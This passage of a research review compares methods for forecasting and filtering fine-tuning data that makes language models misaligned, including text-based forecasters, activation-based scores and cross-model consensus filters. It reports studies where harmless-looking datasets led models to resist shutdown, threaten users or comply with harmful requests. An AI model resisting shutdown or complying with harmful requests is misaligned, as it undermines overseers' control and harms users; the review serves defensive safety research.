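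This is a better test of transfer to stronger models than of transfer between families. Four of the five held-out models have close relatives among the 12 weaker models (GPT-4.1 mini, for instance), and only DeepSeek-V3.1 belongs to a new family. The weakest held-out model is also only slightly stronger than the strongest training models, with an estimated score of 24 compared with their 23.

### How much depends on the data and how much on the model

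To compare the influence of data and model, Chen and colleagues coded each training case as 1 if the failure mode emerged and 0 if not. They first measured how much of the squared variation around the overall average the failure mode explained. They then measured how much more they could explain by adding each dataset's average for each failure mode, and then each model's average for each failure mode. The remaining variation depends on the particular combination of model and dataset.

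| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Combination of model and dataset, including noise | 0.40 |

The dataset therefore accounts for more of the variation than the model does, but the combination of the two accounts for the largest share. That share is an upper limit because it includes errors in the labels. The dataset's share depends on the choice of datasets, which here range from harmless to deliberately corrupting. It would probably be smaller in a benchmark of 32 similarly harmful datasets.

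A large remainder doesn't necessarily mean that models disagree about which datasets are worse. In this invented example, all three models agree on the order:

| | Mild dataset | Moderate dataset | Severe dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust model | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overall average is 2/3, and the squared deviations from it sum to 2. The dataset averages (1/3, 2/3 and 1) explain a third of this total, and the model averages explain another third. The last third counts as an interaction between dataset and model, even though no model reverses the order of the datasets. It arises because the labels record only whether a threshold was crossed.

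The benchmark's remainder of 0.40 is therefore compatible with a ranking of datasets that transfers well between models. Testing whether the ranking transfers would require comparing the datasets' order in different models. The remainder matters more to a company that needs a yes-or-no answer about one model, because the dataset's average outcome on other models leaves much of the variation unexplained.

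### Forecasting from the text of the dataset

Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that reads the training data as text and uses no activations. GPT-5 examines 100 to 200 rows of the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the report and a sample of rows to score how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure mode. A logistic regression combines four numbers:

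- α, how often the failure mode emerged in the training cases
- γ, the dataset's score for that failure mode
- B, the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
- b, how often the target model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning

With each number expressed in standard deviations from its average, the predicted probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

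If all four variables are average, p is 12%. B and γ almost always move together, and raising B by one standard deviation, with γ rising accordingly, increases p to 48%. Raising only b by one standard deviation reduces p from 12% to 10%. Since b is the only variable that depends on the target model, the forecast changes much more with the data than with the model.

On the test set, the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, compared with a Brier score of about 0.173 for a constant forecast of 22%. The AUROC depends on which models and datasets are held out. Over 200 random splits, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

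Frontier language models did much worse when given 100 training examples and a description of the target model and asked for a probability. AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 across 17 of these models. Target models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance.

Calibration was a separate problem. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers that the regression uses, its AUROC rose to 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. (The prompts described the threshold rule but did not give the value of τ for each model.)

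Much of the forecaster's success comes from differences in how common the failure modes are. The base rate α alone has an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any of the prompted frontier models. But α is the same for every dataset, so within a single failure mode it is no better than chance. Adding the other three numbers raises the average AUROC within a failure mode to 0.792, which is the relevant figure for a company choosing between datasets.

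Within a single dataset, α alone reaches 0.824 and the full forecaster only 0.841. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the forecaster as mostly estimating how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

Outcomes on weaker models helped to predict outcomes on stronger ones. When three frontier language models received a table showing how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset, the AUROC of their predictions rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven did not help.

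This is direct evidence that models respond similarly enough for one model's response to help predict another's. The company with the 8-billion-parameter model can therefore use a simple alternative to activations, which is to fine-tune the small model on its data and see what happens. A predictor built from the small model's activations should do better than this, or at least take less compute.

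A filtering experiment shows a limit to this similarity. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the same 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. They then repeated the training twice, once without 244 conversations that a forecaster-guided filter removed and once without 244 picked at random. The table gives the average increase in misaligned choices over 15 failure modes, in percentage points, with decreases counted as zero.

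| Target model | All 1,000 | After filtering | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter did better than random removal in the first two models and worse in GPT-4.1. No version of the data had much effect on Qwen3.6-27B. The numbers are small, and the increase from 2.05 to 4.08 after deleting random conversations suggests they are noisy. Still, a filter that works on one model can be useless or worse on another.

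### A yardstick for activation-based methods

Chen and colleagues did not run any activation-based method on their benchmark. They discuss Wang and colleagues' MDF but point out that it requires access to activations, which closed models do not provide. This obstacle is smaller than they suggest, because GPT-4.1 is the only closed model among the five held out and accounts for at most 9 of the 27 model-dataset combinations in the test set. Researchers could run MDF or compute projection differences for the remaining combinations.

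The nearest substitute the researchers could run on every model was b, the model's rate of misaligned choices before fine-tuning. Used alone, b had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than chance. This is little evidence against MDF, because b does not depend on the training data and so cannot distinguish a harmful dataset from a harmless one. The labels also partly explain its poor result, because they measure the increase over the starting rate, and models with a higher starting rate tend to show a smaller increase.

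The text forecaster is still a useful baseline. An activation-based method that scores below 0.801 on the same cases would do worse than a four-variable regression and two language models that read the data. Activation-based methods are more likely to improve predictions of how different models respond to the same dataset, where the text forecaster has little information to use.

Projections computed inside each target model could capture some of these differences. Score transfer gives every target model the same score for a dataset, as reading the text does, so it cannot explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-27B respond differently to the same conversations, however good the source model's activations are.

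Success on this benchmark would also need checking against freely written answers. The researchers had GPT-5.5 hold long test conversations with versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered UltraChat data, and found no clear benefit from filtering.

### Side effects that readers miss

Activation-based predictors would be most useful for harmful data that looks harmless, since language models may be able to judge the risk of other datasets from their text. That use depends on the data's effects recurring in other models, which *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested.

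Researchers ran an automated search for small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used Qwen3-1.7B and produced 6,575 datasets, each of which increased one of eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

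The researchers then fine-tuned five other models on every dataset: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion. For 72% of the datasets, the target behaviour increased significantly in all five. Over 90% of the datasets worked on the Llama models and 82% on Qwen3-14B, so most datasets still worked when the model family changed, at least between small models. The share that worked on all five models varied by behaviour, from 85% for the nineteenth-century persona to 55% for encouraging drunk driving.

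This test is less strict than the one in AlignmentForecastBench, because Ye and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and did not subtract the effect of harmless fine-tuning. That could matter, because 67% of the 64 datasets they examined in a study with human readers made Qwen3-1.7B resist shutdown more, although only an eighth of them targeted that behavior. The researchers think fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers. Some of the 72% may therefore reflect what almost any small fine-tuning run does. But some effects did not recur when the researchers retrained a model on the same data, so part of the remaining 28% may be chance.

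In the study with human readers, machine learning researchers had to pick a behaviour that the dataset induced. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which most of the datasets induced. This task is easier than AlignmentForecastBench, where the forecaster has to predict whether a given failure mode will pass a threshold in a given model.

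Effects that are hard to predict from a dataset's text transferred less often. Three language models tried to identify each dataset's target behaviour from a list of eight. Of the datasets they identified correctly, 84% worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three got wrong. The search may have found some datasets that exploit peculiarities of Qwen3-1.7B, with effects that a reader would not predict and another model would not learn.

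Even so, over half of the datasets on which all three readers failed affected every model. This sometimes overstates the readers' errors, because a dataset can induce behaviours other than its target. If activations in a source model reveal these effects before training, a score computed from them could help predict the effects on other models when reading the data fails. Ye and colleagues released the collection partly so that researchers can test prediction methods on it.

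## Repeating the same prediction method on each model

The simplest way to capture how models differ in their response to the same data is to rebuild the predictor inside each target model.

### Simulating fine-tuning with an average activation

MDF (Manipulating Data Features), the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from the average last-token activation of the n training examples at each layer l:

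h(l) = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ(l)

On test questions, the activations a(l) at every layer then become

ã(l) = a(l) + α · h(l)

When the factor α is 0, the predicted rate of the unwanted behaviour is the model's rate before fine-tuning. The method assumes that training would push the model towards whatever the examples' activations have in common, including features a reader wouldn't notice.

Half of the test datasets come from work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. A language model told to love one target (pandas, Ronald Reagan, the UK or New York City) wrote the examples, and the researchers filtered out anything that appeared related to the target. They asked Qwen3-14B for its favourite animal, leader or place, and the table gives the percentage of its answers that named the target.

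| Target | Before fine-tuning | MDF prediction | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close, the one for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. All four predictions are increases of between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. MDF ranks the four changes correctly, but some of its predictions differ by as little as 0.2 points, so this may be luck.

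The New York result shows something that MDF cannot detect. Fine-tuning on neutral data also made the model stop naming New York, with the rate falling to 0.8%, so the collapse came from fine-tuning as such. The biased data actually left the rate slightly higher than the neutral data did. MDF sees only what the examples contain, and it predicted no notable change for the neutral data. (The count for this model includes its reasoning before the answer, so part of the collapse could be a change in how it reasons.)

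The signal that MDF is meant to detect was present in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12b. When Wang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, "New York City" was more probable with the biased data than with the neutral data, especially towards the end of each example. Finding a signal in the data was therefore not enough to predict the behaviour.

The other four datasets test safety more directly. Two contain harmless instructions and answers, and two contain code. The outcome is the attack success rate on 200 adversarial prompts, which was 40.75% before fine-tuning.

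| Dataset | Examples | MDF prediction (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on safety topics | 100 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions on other topics | 100 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 6,000 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

MDF correctly predicts an increase in all four cases, but it ranks every dataset two places away from its correct position, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × 16 / (4 × 15) = −0.6. With only four cases, a random order would do at least this badly about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that MDF ranks datasets worse than chance, but it also provides no evidence that the ranking is useful.

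MDF orders the datasets correctly within each pair but not between the instructions and the code, possibly because of dataset size. It averages the activations into a single vector whether there are 100 or 6,000 of them, so it ignores how much longer the model trains on the larger dataset.

### What follows from choosing the factor afterwards

The best value of the factor α in MDF differs between models and tasks. Wang and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. They also describe this result as the one from the largest factor at which the model still writes coherently. The next table shows the predicted attack success rates at different factors for the two instruction datasets. A negative factor subtracts the average instead of adding it.

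| Factor | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 |
| Other topics | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 |

Each reported prediction is the highest value at any factor of 0 or more. A factor of 0 reproduces the starting rate, so MDF can never predict a decrease under this rule. Predicting the right direction in four cases where the rate rose is therefore no achievement, and MDF could not have predicted the collapse for New York from any dataset.

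The rule also makes the size of the prediction hard to interpret. At a factor of 3, the text becomes incoherent, so the attack success rate drops to about 1%. The highest prediction therefore depends on how much the model can be altered before its text becomes incoherent, which has no obvious connection to how much training will alter it. For Reagan, the predictions peaked at between 17.6% and 21.4% for samples of 4 to 256 training examples, so no factor would have given a prediction near the observed 98.4%. For the two instruction datasets, a factor of 1 would have given more accurate predictions than the reported ones.

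For the data on safety topics, subtracting the average raised the attack success rate at least as much as adding it, so the prediction there can't depend on the direction in which the data pushes the model. Adding a random vector lowered the rate to 35.7%, so not every disturbance weakens refusals. Still, a fair test of MDF would include the reversed vector as a control. With the data on other topics, only adding the average made a clear difference.

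The researchers also use a threshold that varies by model and task. If a predicted preference differs from the starting rate by less than this threshold, they count it as no change. A company could choose both settings without any fine-tuning, for example by basing the factor on how coherent the text is and the threshold on MDF's predictions for neutral data. The published results don't show how well MDF works with settings chosen this way.

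When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MDF predicted a panda rate of 23.2%, but the observed rate was 63.4%. For Qwen3-14B, it had predicted almost the same rate, 25.8%, and the observed rate was only 30%. MDF therefore predicted the increase in both models but not the large difference between them, which a method that examines the target model's internals should be able to detect. Its predictions for Gemma-3-12b were closer to the outcomes.

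These two other models were tested only on pandas and New York. All the evidence on attack success rate comes from Qwen3-14B, so MDF has been replicated across models for stated preferences but not yet for safety.

### From influence functions to the projection difference

The projection difference avoids the problem of choosing a factor because it only ranks data and doesn't simulate behaviour. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper on directions for character traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate it as

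score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the direction for the trait, x the prompt, y the training response and y′ the model's own answer.

They also derive it from influence functions, an older method for estimating how a single training example affects a model. The influence of an example z on a behaviour φ is

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇φ are the gradients of the loss on the example and of the behaviour with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. Concept Influence, the method the paper is named after, replaces φ with the projection of the model's activations onto v, so the score measures the effect on a trait instead of on one answer.

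Three simplifications lead from there to the projection difference. The first ignores the curvature. The second assumes that a change to the weights moves the activations on a test question the same way it moves those on the training example. The result then depends on how the loss pushes the training example's activations along v, and the third estimates this push from the gap between the training response and the model's own answer.

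The second assumption is plausible when the training data resembles the test questions but doubtful otherwise, and the experiments fit this. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, code and school mathematics, each half normal and half faulty. They scored every example, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the model again on the rest and had a language model rate how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were. On Qwen2.5-7B, projection scores did better than classical influence functions for opinions and medical advice. For mathematical mistakes, which have little to do with being evil, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A simpler score, v · a(x, y), which leaves out the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely.

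This should worry a company that wants to catch side effects nobody would guess from the data, because those are the cases where the training data and test questions look least alike.

Kowal and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, using directions from that model. Scores based on a direction again identified harmful examples, but the methods ranked differently. Influence functions now did worse than the direction-based methods for both evil and sycophancy, and the simpler score worked well. The insecure code dataset could not be used to test the methods because it did not make Llama misaligned. The general approach therefore replicated, but the best variant depended on the model, the trait and the data.

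Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler score, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. Concept Influence was the best method on Qwen for the evil trait. The two projection scores need only the original model, but Concept Influence takes its test questions and answers from the fine-tuned model, so it is more a way to explain a training run than to predict one.

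A test on Qwen2-7B used real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the simpler score ranked as safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the evil score reached only 0.8. The evil score may be lower partly because the model trained on much less data.

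### A compliance filter on three models

Zhang and colleagues' DataShield uses the same kind of score with a direction for compliance. (Wu and colleagues have a different method with the same name.) Zhang's team ran six tests, using three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) with two datasets (Dolly and Alpaca). They used a new direction and new selections of 1,000 examples for each model. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests.

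| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Lowest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 1.50 | 36.75 | 63.75 |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.75 | 2.00 | 37.00 | 91.00 |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 0.75 | 26.25 | 47.00 |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 3.25 | 21.50 | 84.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 0.00 | 26.25 | 45.50 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 10.20 | 26.75 | 83.50 |

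The order is the same in every row, and the differences are far too large to be noise in the evaluation. This is the best evidence that an activation-based method for predicting fine-tuning risk works on more than one model family. The prediction is made before training, and the model's behaviour is measured after fine-tuning.

The study also reports a correlation above 0.9 on all three models between the average projection difference of a dataset's responses and GPT-4's ratings of how fully they comply. The test covers seven datasets, each with responses that comply and responses that refuse. For Alpaca and Dolly, the refusals are stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that". Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune any models for this test, so it shows only that the direction separates compliance from refusal.

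Two separate groups can easily produce a high correlation. Suppose that there are equal numbers of refusals and compliant responses, that refusals average 0 and compliant responses average 1 on both measures, and that within each group the measures are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.15. The correlation is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15²) ≈ 0.92. Ordinary training data consists almost entirely of compliant responses, and this correlation would not show which of those are riskier.

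The ranking replicates across models better than the size of the effect does. When the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 random Alpaca examples, Llama-3 reached an attack success rate of 24%, while the other two models reached 62%. When they used each model's 1,000 highest-scoring examples instead, Llama-3 was the worst affected. The scores are not calibrated to predict attack success rates.

A company would be more likely to remove the riskiest examples than to train on only the safest ones. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the 10,000 examples lowered the attack success rate in all six combinations. The largest reduction was from 62% to 27%, for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca. On Dolly, the rates after filtering were still 47% to 60%, compared with 10% to 13% before fine-tuning. The figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly may be unreliable, because two rows of results, including the unfiltered baseline, match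 rows for Llama-3 on all three benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

A score computed from the target model's own activations can pick out more harmful examples than a text-only classifier, though the advantage varies by model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that reads only the text, gives an example the same score whatever the target model. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples it scored as riskiest raised the attack success rate to 82.5% in Llama-3 and 80% in Qwen2.5, but only to 41% in Llama-3.1. The 1,000 examples chosen with Llama-3.1's own activations raised that model's rate to 85%. On Qwen2.5, choosing examples by activations beat the classifier by only 3.5 points.

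Simple features of the text may still explain much of the success. In all three models, the riskiest Dolly examples had much longer responses than the safest ones. The riskiest were mostly brainstorming and open-ended questions, while the safest were mostly classification and questions about a supplied passage. Training on 1,000 long answers also involves more text than training on 1,000 short ones. None of the competing methods in the study ranks examples by length alone, so it's unclear how much the activations add beyond length.

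### Predicting which questions will go wrong

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* asks a different question. Given a model and a dataset, it tries to predict which test questions will get harmful answers after fine-tuning. The researchers recorded the activation aᵢ of each question i in the last layer before fine-tuning, took 150 random directions dⱼ, and computed the squared projections

(aᵢ · dⱼ)²

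The researchers then fit a Lasso regression, which drops predictors that don't help much, to predict each question's average harmlessness score after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 100. They tested it on questions they had left out of the fit.

The researchers ran the regressions on three combinations of model and data, using activations from the chat model and from the pretrained model it was built on. The regressions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores between questions. Predicting the average score for every question gives a typical error of 24 to 26.5 points, and the regressions reduced this by 3 to 8 points. When they shuffled the scores 200 times, no regression on the shuffled scores did as well, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance.

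Activations from the pretrained model, which has had no safety training, worked about as well as those from the chat model. This suggests that the predictor relies more on the content of the question than on anything specific to the chat model's safety training. Some topics offer more opportunity for harm. A regression on a general-purpose text embedding would show whether the model's own activations improve the prediction, but the study doesn't include one.

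The activations predict harmlessness after fine-tuning better than the pretrained model's answers do. On the two larger question sets, the pretrained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the scores after fine-tuning, which corresponds to only 9% of the variation.

A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning cannot show which of two datasets is more dangerous, because they are the same whatever the training data. Information about the dataset comes only from the scores used to fit the regression. For the same model and questions, the regressions explained 46% to 52% of the variation after training on financial advice and 22% to 38% after training on insecure code.

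The study also measured how much of each test question's activation lies in the space that the training prompts' activations occupy. Activations with more overlap shifted in directions more like those of the training prompts, which could help predict where the effects of fine-tuning will spread. But this result concerns the direction of the internal shift, not whether the answers become harmful.

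The study provides only narrow evidence of replication. The activation experiments used Qwen2.5-32B and its coding variant, two models of the same family and size, and the researchers acknowledge that other families still need testing. The fitted regression could not be transferred to another model anyway, because a random direction in one model has no counterpart in another.

### The most informative layer differs

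Zhang and colleagues choose the layer for each model by a rule that requires no fine-tuning. For each layer, they measure how well the direction v separates compliant from refusing responses:

score(l) = vᵀ S_between v / vᵀ (S_between + S_within) v

S_between describes the variation between the two groups and S_within describes the variation inside them, so the score is the share of the variation along v that separates the groups. The layer with the highest score is selected. This is layer 14 of 32 in both Llama models and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same relative depth as in the Llama models would be about layer 12. The directions that Kowal and colleagues used for evil and sycophancy show a similar pattern, with layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

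Measuring activations at the wrong layer can miss most of a relation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, the overlap between training and test prompts explained 84% of the variation in how similarly their last-token activations shifted at layer 32, halfway through the model, but only 26% at layer 64, the last layer. The regressions that predict harmlessness used layer 64, so a middle layer might have given better predictions.

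*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) provides the most explicit evidence on how the informative layers vary between models. The researchers trained logistic regressions on the activations of individual layers to recognise harmful prompts before the model writes anything. These classifiers reached an AUROC above 0.9 across five Phi, Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the most informative layers differed by family and size. The researchers concluded that a single fixed layer may not transfer to another architecture.

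The method combines risk scores from several layers. Each layer gives a score between 0 and 1, and the method takes the mean, maximum or weighted average of these scores. If three layers give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.9. The mean is less sensitive to one bad layer. The maximum keeps a strong signal that appears in only one layer, but it also keeps that layer's false alarms.

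Pooling does little harm in their case because early and late layers each reached an AUROC of about 0.9 alone. It might work less well for a signal concentrated in a few layers, which a mean over all layers would dilute. The scores must also be on a common scale, as probabilities are. With raw projections, a layer with larger activations would dominate the mean. MDF also avoids choosing a layer, but more crudely, by adding the average activation at every layer.

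The classifiers also differ in what they predict. Goel and colleagues detect whether a prompt is harmful, which models can usually still recognise after harmless fine-tuning has made them comply with harmful requests. Goel and colleagues use the score during training to keep the model closer to its original behaviour when the data looks dangerous. No one has yet tested whether pooling would improve a score that ranks harmless-looking data by risk.

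Pooling also requires new classifiers for each model, one per layer, fitted to that model's activations. The rule for combining their scores can be reused, as can the compliance filter's rule for choosing a layer.

### What a shared procedure says about the models

The compliance filter is the clearest success. The same instructions produce a useful ranking in three models from two families. The company with a 70-billion-parameter target would still be going beyond the evidence, because no replication used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

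This success doesn't show that the models are alike inside, because each direction ranked data only for its own model. A stricter test would be to fine-tune Qwen2.5 on the 1,000 examples that Llama-3's direction ranked highest. If these examples did as much damage as Qwen2.5's own selection, the ranking would not have to be rebuilt for each model. Zhang and colleagues had the scores needed for this test, but they fine-tuned each model only on its own selection.

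## Scoring data with one model and fine-tuning another

Other groups have ranked training examples with one model and fine-tuned a different model on the result, a kind of test that the compliance filter still lacks. The most direct evidence about activations comes from the filter of Wu and colleagues, which does not use the internals of the models it is meant to protect.

### A risk score averaged over three models

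Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as source models. To choose three layers in each, they first scaled one layer's weights at a time up or down by 10% or 20%, gave the model 110 harmless instructions that sound alarming (such as how to "kill time"), and measured how much the number of refusals changed. They kept the layers with the largest effect.

They then took 100 harmful instructions, each paired with one answer that refuses and one that complies. For every answer they recorded the last token's activation in the three layers, joined the three lists of numbers into one, and scaled it to length one. A difference of averages would give a single direction. Wu and colleagues instead looked for the 16 directions that best account for the refusing activations, and another 16 for the complying ones. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

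S = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

which they computed separately for each group of n activations hᵢ. Each set of 16 directions spans a subspace, one safe and one unsafe. For a training example with activation h, the alignment with a subspace is the share of h's squared length that lies inside it:

φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

The columns of U are the 16 directions. An example's risk score is its alignment with the unsafe subspace minus its alignment with the safe one.

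Suppose each activation had three numbers, the unsafe subspace covered the first two axes, and the safe subspace covered the last two. The activation (2, 2, 1) has a squared length of 9, of which 8 lies in the unsafe subspace and 5 in the safe one, so its score is 8/9 − 5/9 = 1/3. The second number adds 4/9 to both terms, so it doesn't affect the difference.

The "consensus" is the mean of the three models' scores, so the models don't have to agree. Requiring agreement by using the lowest score, which is high only if every model rates the example as risky, works worse. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the four target models had an average attack success rate of 25.5% on one benchmark after training on Dolly data filtered this way, compared with 21.9% for the highest score and 10.6% for the mean. Because the mean uses raw scores, a source model whose scores vary more has more influence on the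 ranking.

The filter removes the highest-scoring fifth of the examples, and every target model trains on the same remaining data. Another version keeps all the text but excludes the riskiest fifth of response segments from the training loss, so those segments still serve as context but the target model isn't trained to produce them. Because an activation reflects everything before it, a risky word would also raise the scores of the harmless words that follow. The researchers therefore score each token by half the change since the previous token, and give each segment its highest token score.

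### Protection for models the filter never read

The main targets were Phi-3-medium, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-12B, all fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives their attack success rates (%) on the HarmBench requests after training on Dolly.

| Target | All data | Random fifth removed | Riskiest fifth removed | Riskiest segments masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 78.5 | 73.1 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
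| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 34.8 | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.2 | 49.8 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 18.1 |

Removing the riskiest fifth lowers the average from 55.7% to 17.9%. Removing a random fifth lowers it to 46.8%, so about a quarter of the benefit may come from training on less data. Results on Alpaca were similar. Phi-3 and the two Gemma models belong to families that the filter had not used, but Qwen3-4B is a later relative of a source model.

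Filtering seems to reduce usefulness only slightly. GPT-4o compared each fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary instructions with the same model's answers before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won 68.1% of the time when trained on all the data, 67.7% with the riskiest examples removed and 67.2% with segments masked. Removing examples lowered the win rate by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight combinations of target model and dataset, which is oddly uniform for a judged comparison. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged two of the target models, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points.

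Wu and colleagues also tested older methods both with scores from other models and with scores from the target's own internals. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much worse the methods perform when the scores come from another model. The table shows HarmBench rates after training on Dolly, averaged over the four targets.

| Method | What it uses | Scores from other models | Scores from the target |
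|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A ranker trained on losses | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Bi-Anchor | Gradients | 33.9 | 28.4 |
| LARF | Activations | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| SOT | Distance from safe and harmful data | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| TOSS | Token-by-token risk | 48.7 | 30.5 |
| Consensus filter (removal) | Activations in three models | 17.9 | Not tested |

The four older methods that select or weight whole examples lose 2 to 6 points on average when they use another model's scores, much less than the filters gain. On Gemma-3, all four did at least as well with another model's scores as with its own. TOSS loses 18 points, probably because its masks follow one model's token boundaries.

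The consensus filter beats every older method, even when those methods use the target model's internals. This shows that its score is better, but something may still be lost in transfer. Measuring that loss would require computing the same subspace score inside a target model.

The filtered data also helped two much larger models. Removing the riskiest fifth of the data, rather than a random fifth, reduced the HarmBench rate from 28.7% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 64.8% to 37.8% for Llama-3-70B. These models are as large as the one the company wants to fine-tune, but the source models include a smaller model from each of their families. The company's 70-billion-parameter target comes from a different family than any of its source models, and that case is still untested.

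### One source model or several

Attack success generally fell as the researchers added source models, though with diminishing returns. The average rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, was 13.38% with three sources and 13.08% with four.

Different source models identify partly overlapping sets of examples as risky. Wu and colleagues compared four source models in pairs, using the fifth of examples that each model scored as riskiest. The average Jaccard overlap (shared examples divided by all examples in either set) was 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly. Two models therefore share roughly 68% of their selections on Alpaca and 59% on Dolly, compared with 20% expected by chance. Their orderings of examples matched much less closely, with rank correlations of only 0.08 and 0.22.

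The models tend to flag different types of task. On Dolly, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 flagged many general questions and brainstorming requests, Mistral flagged more requests to extract information from a passage, and Gemma-2 flagged more requests for summaries.

A simple model shows why averaging helps. Suppose that every source model's score is the sum of a shared component and an independent error, with the same variances in each model. If two models' scores correlate at r, the average of K models' scores correlates with the shared component at

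√(K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r))

If the scores from different models correlate at r = 0.22, one model's score has a correlation of 0.47 with the component they share, and the average of three models' scores has a correlation of 0.68. The shared component could be a deep property of the example or something as simple as its format, and averaging would strengthen the signal from either.

The choice of a single source model matters too. With SEAL, LARF, SOT and TOSS, scoring the data with Mistral instead of Qwen2.5 led to higher attack success in all 32 comparisons. The differences were all between 2.5 and 3.5 points. Results from separate fine-tuning runs and judged answers would normally vary more than this, so the exact size of the effect deserves little weight.

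It is less clear how much the subspaces contribute. Replacing them with a single average for each kind of answer raised HarmBench rates by about 10 to 12 points on the three targets. However, these results match those for LARF exactly on all three targets and both benchmarks, so they probably come from the same runs. If LARF used only one source model, the comparison changed the number of sources as well as the use of subspaces, and some of the gain would come from the consensus.

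The filter needs the safe subspace as well as the unsafe one. When it removed the examples closest to the unsafe subspace without subtracting their alignment with the safe one, Qwen3-4B reached 46.4%, worse than with no filter.

### Ranking examples by the weight changes they cause

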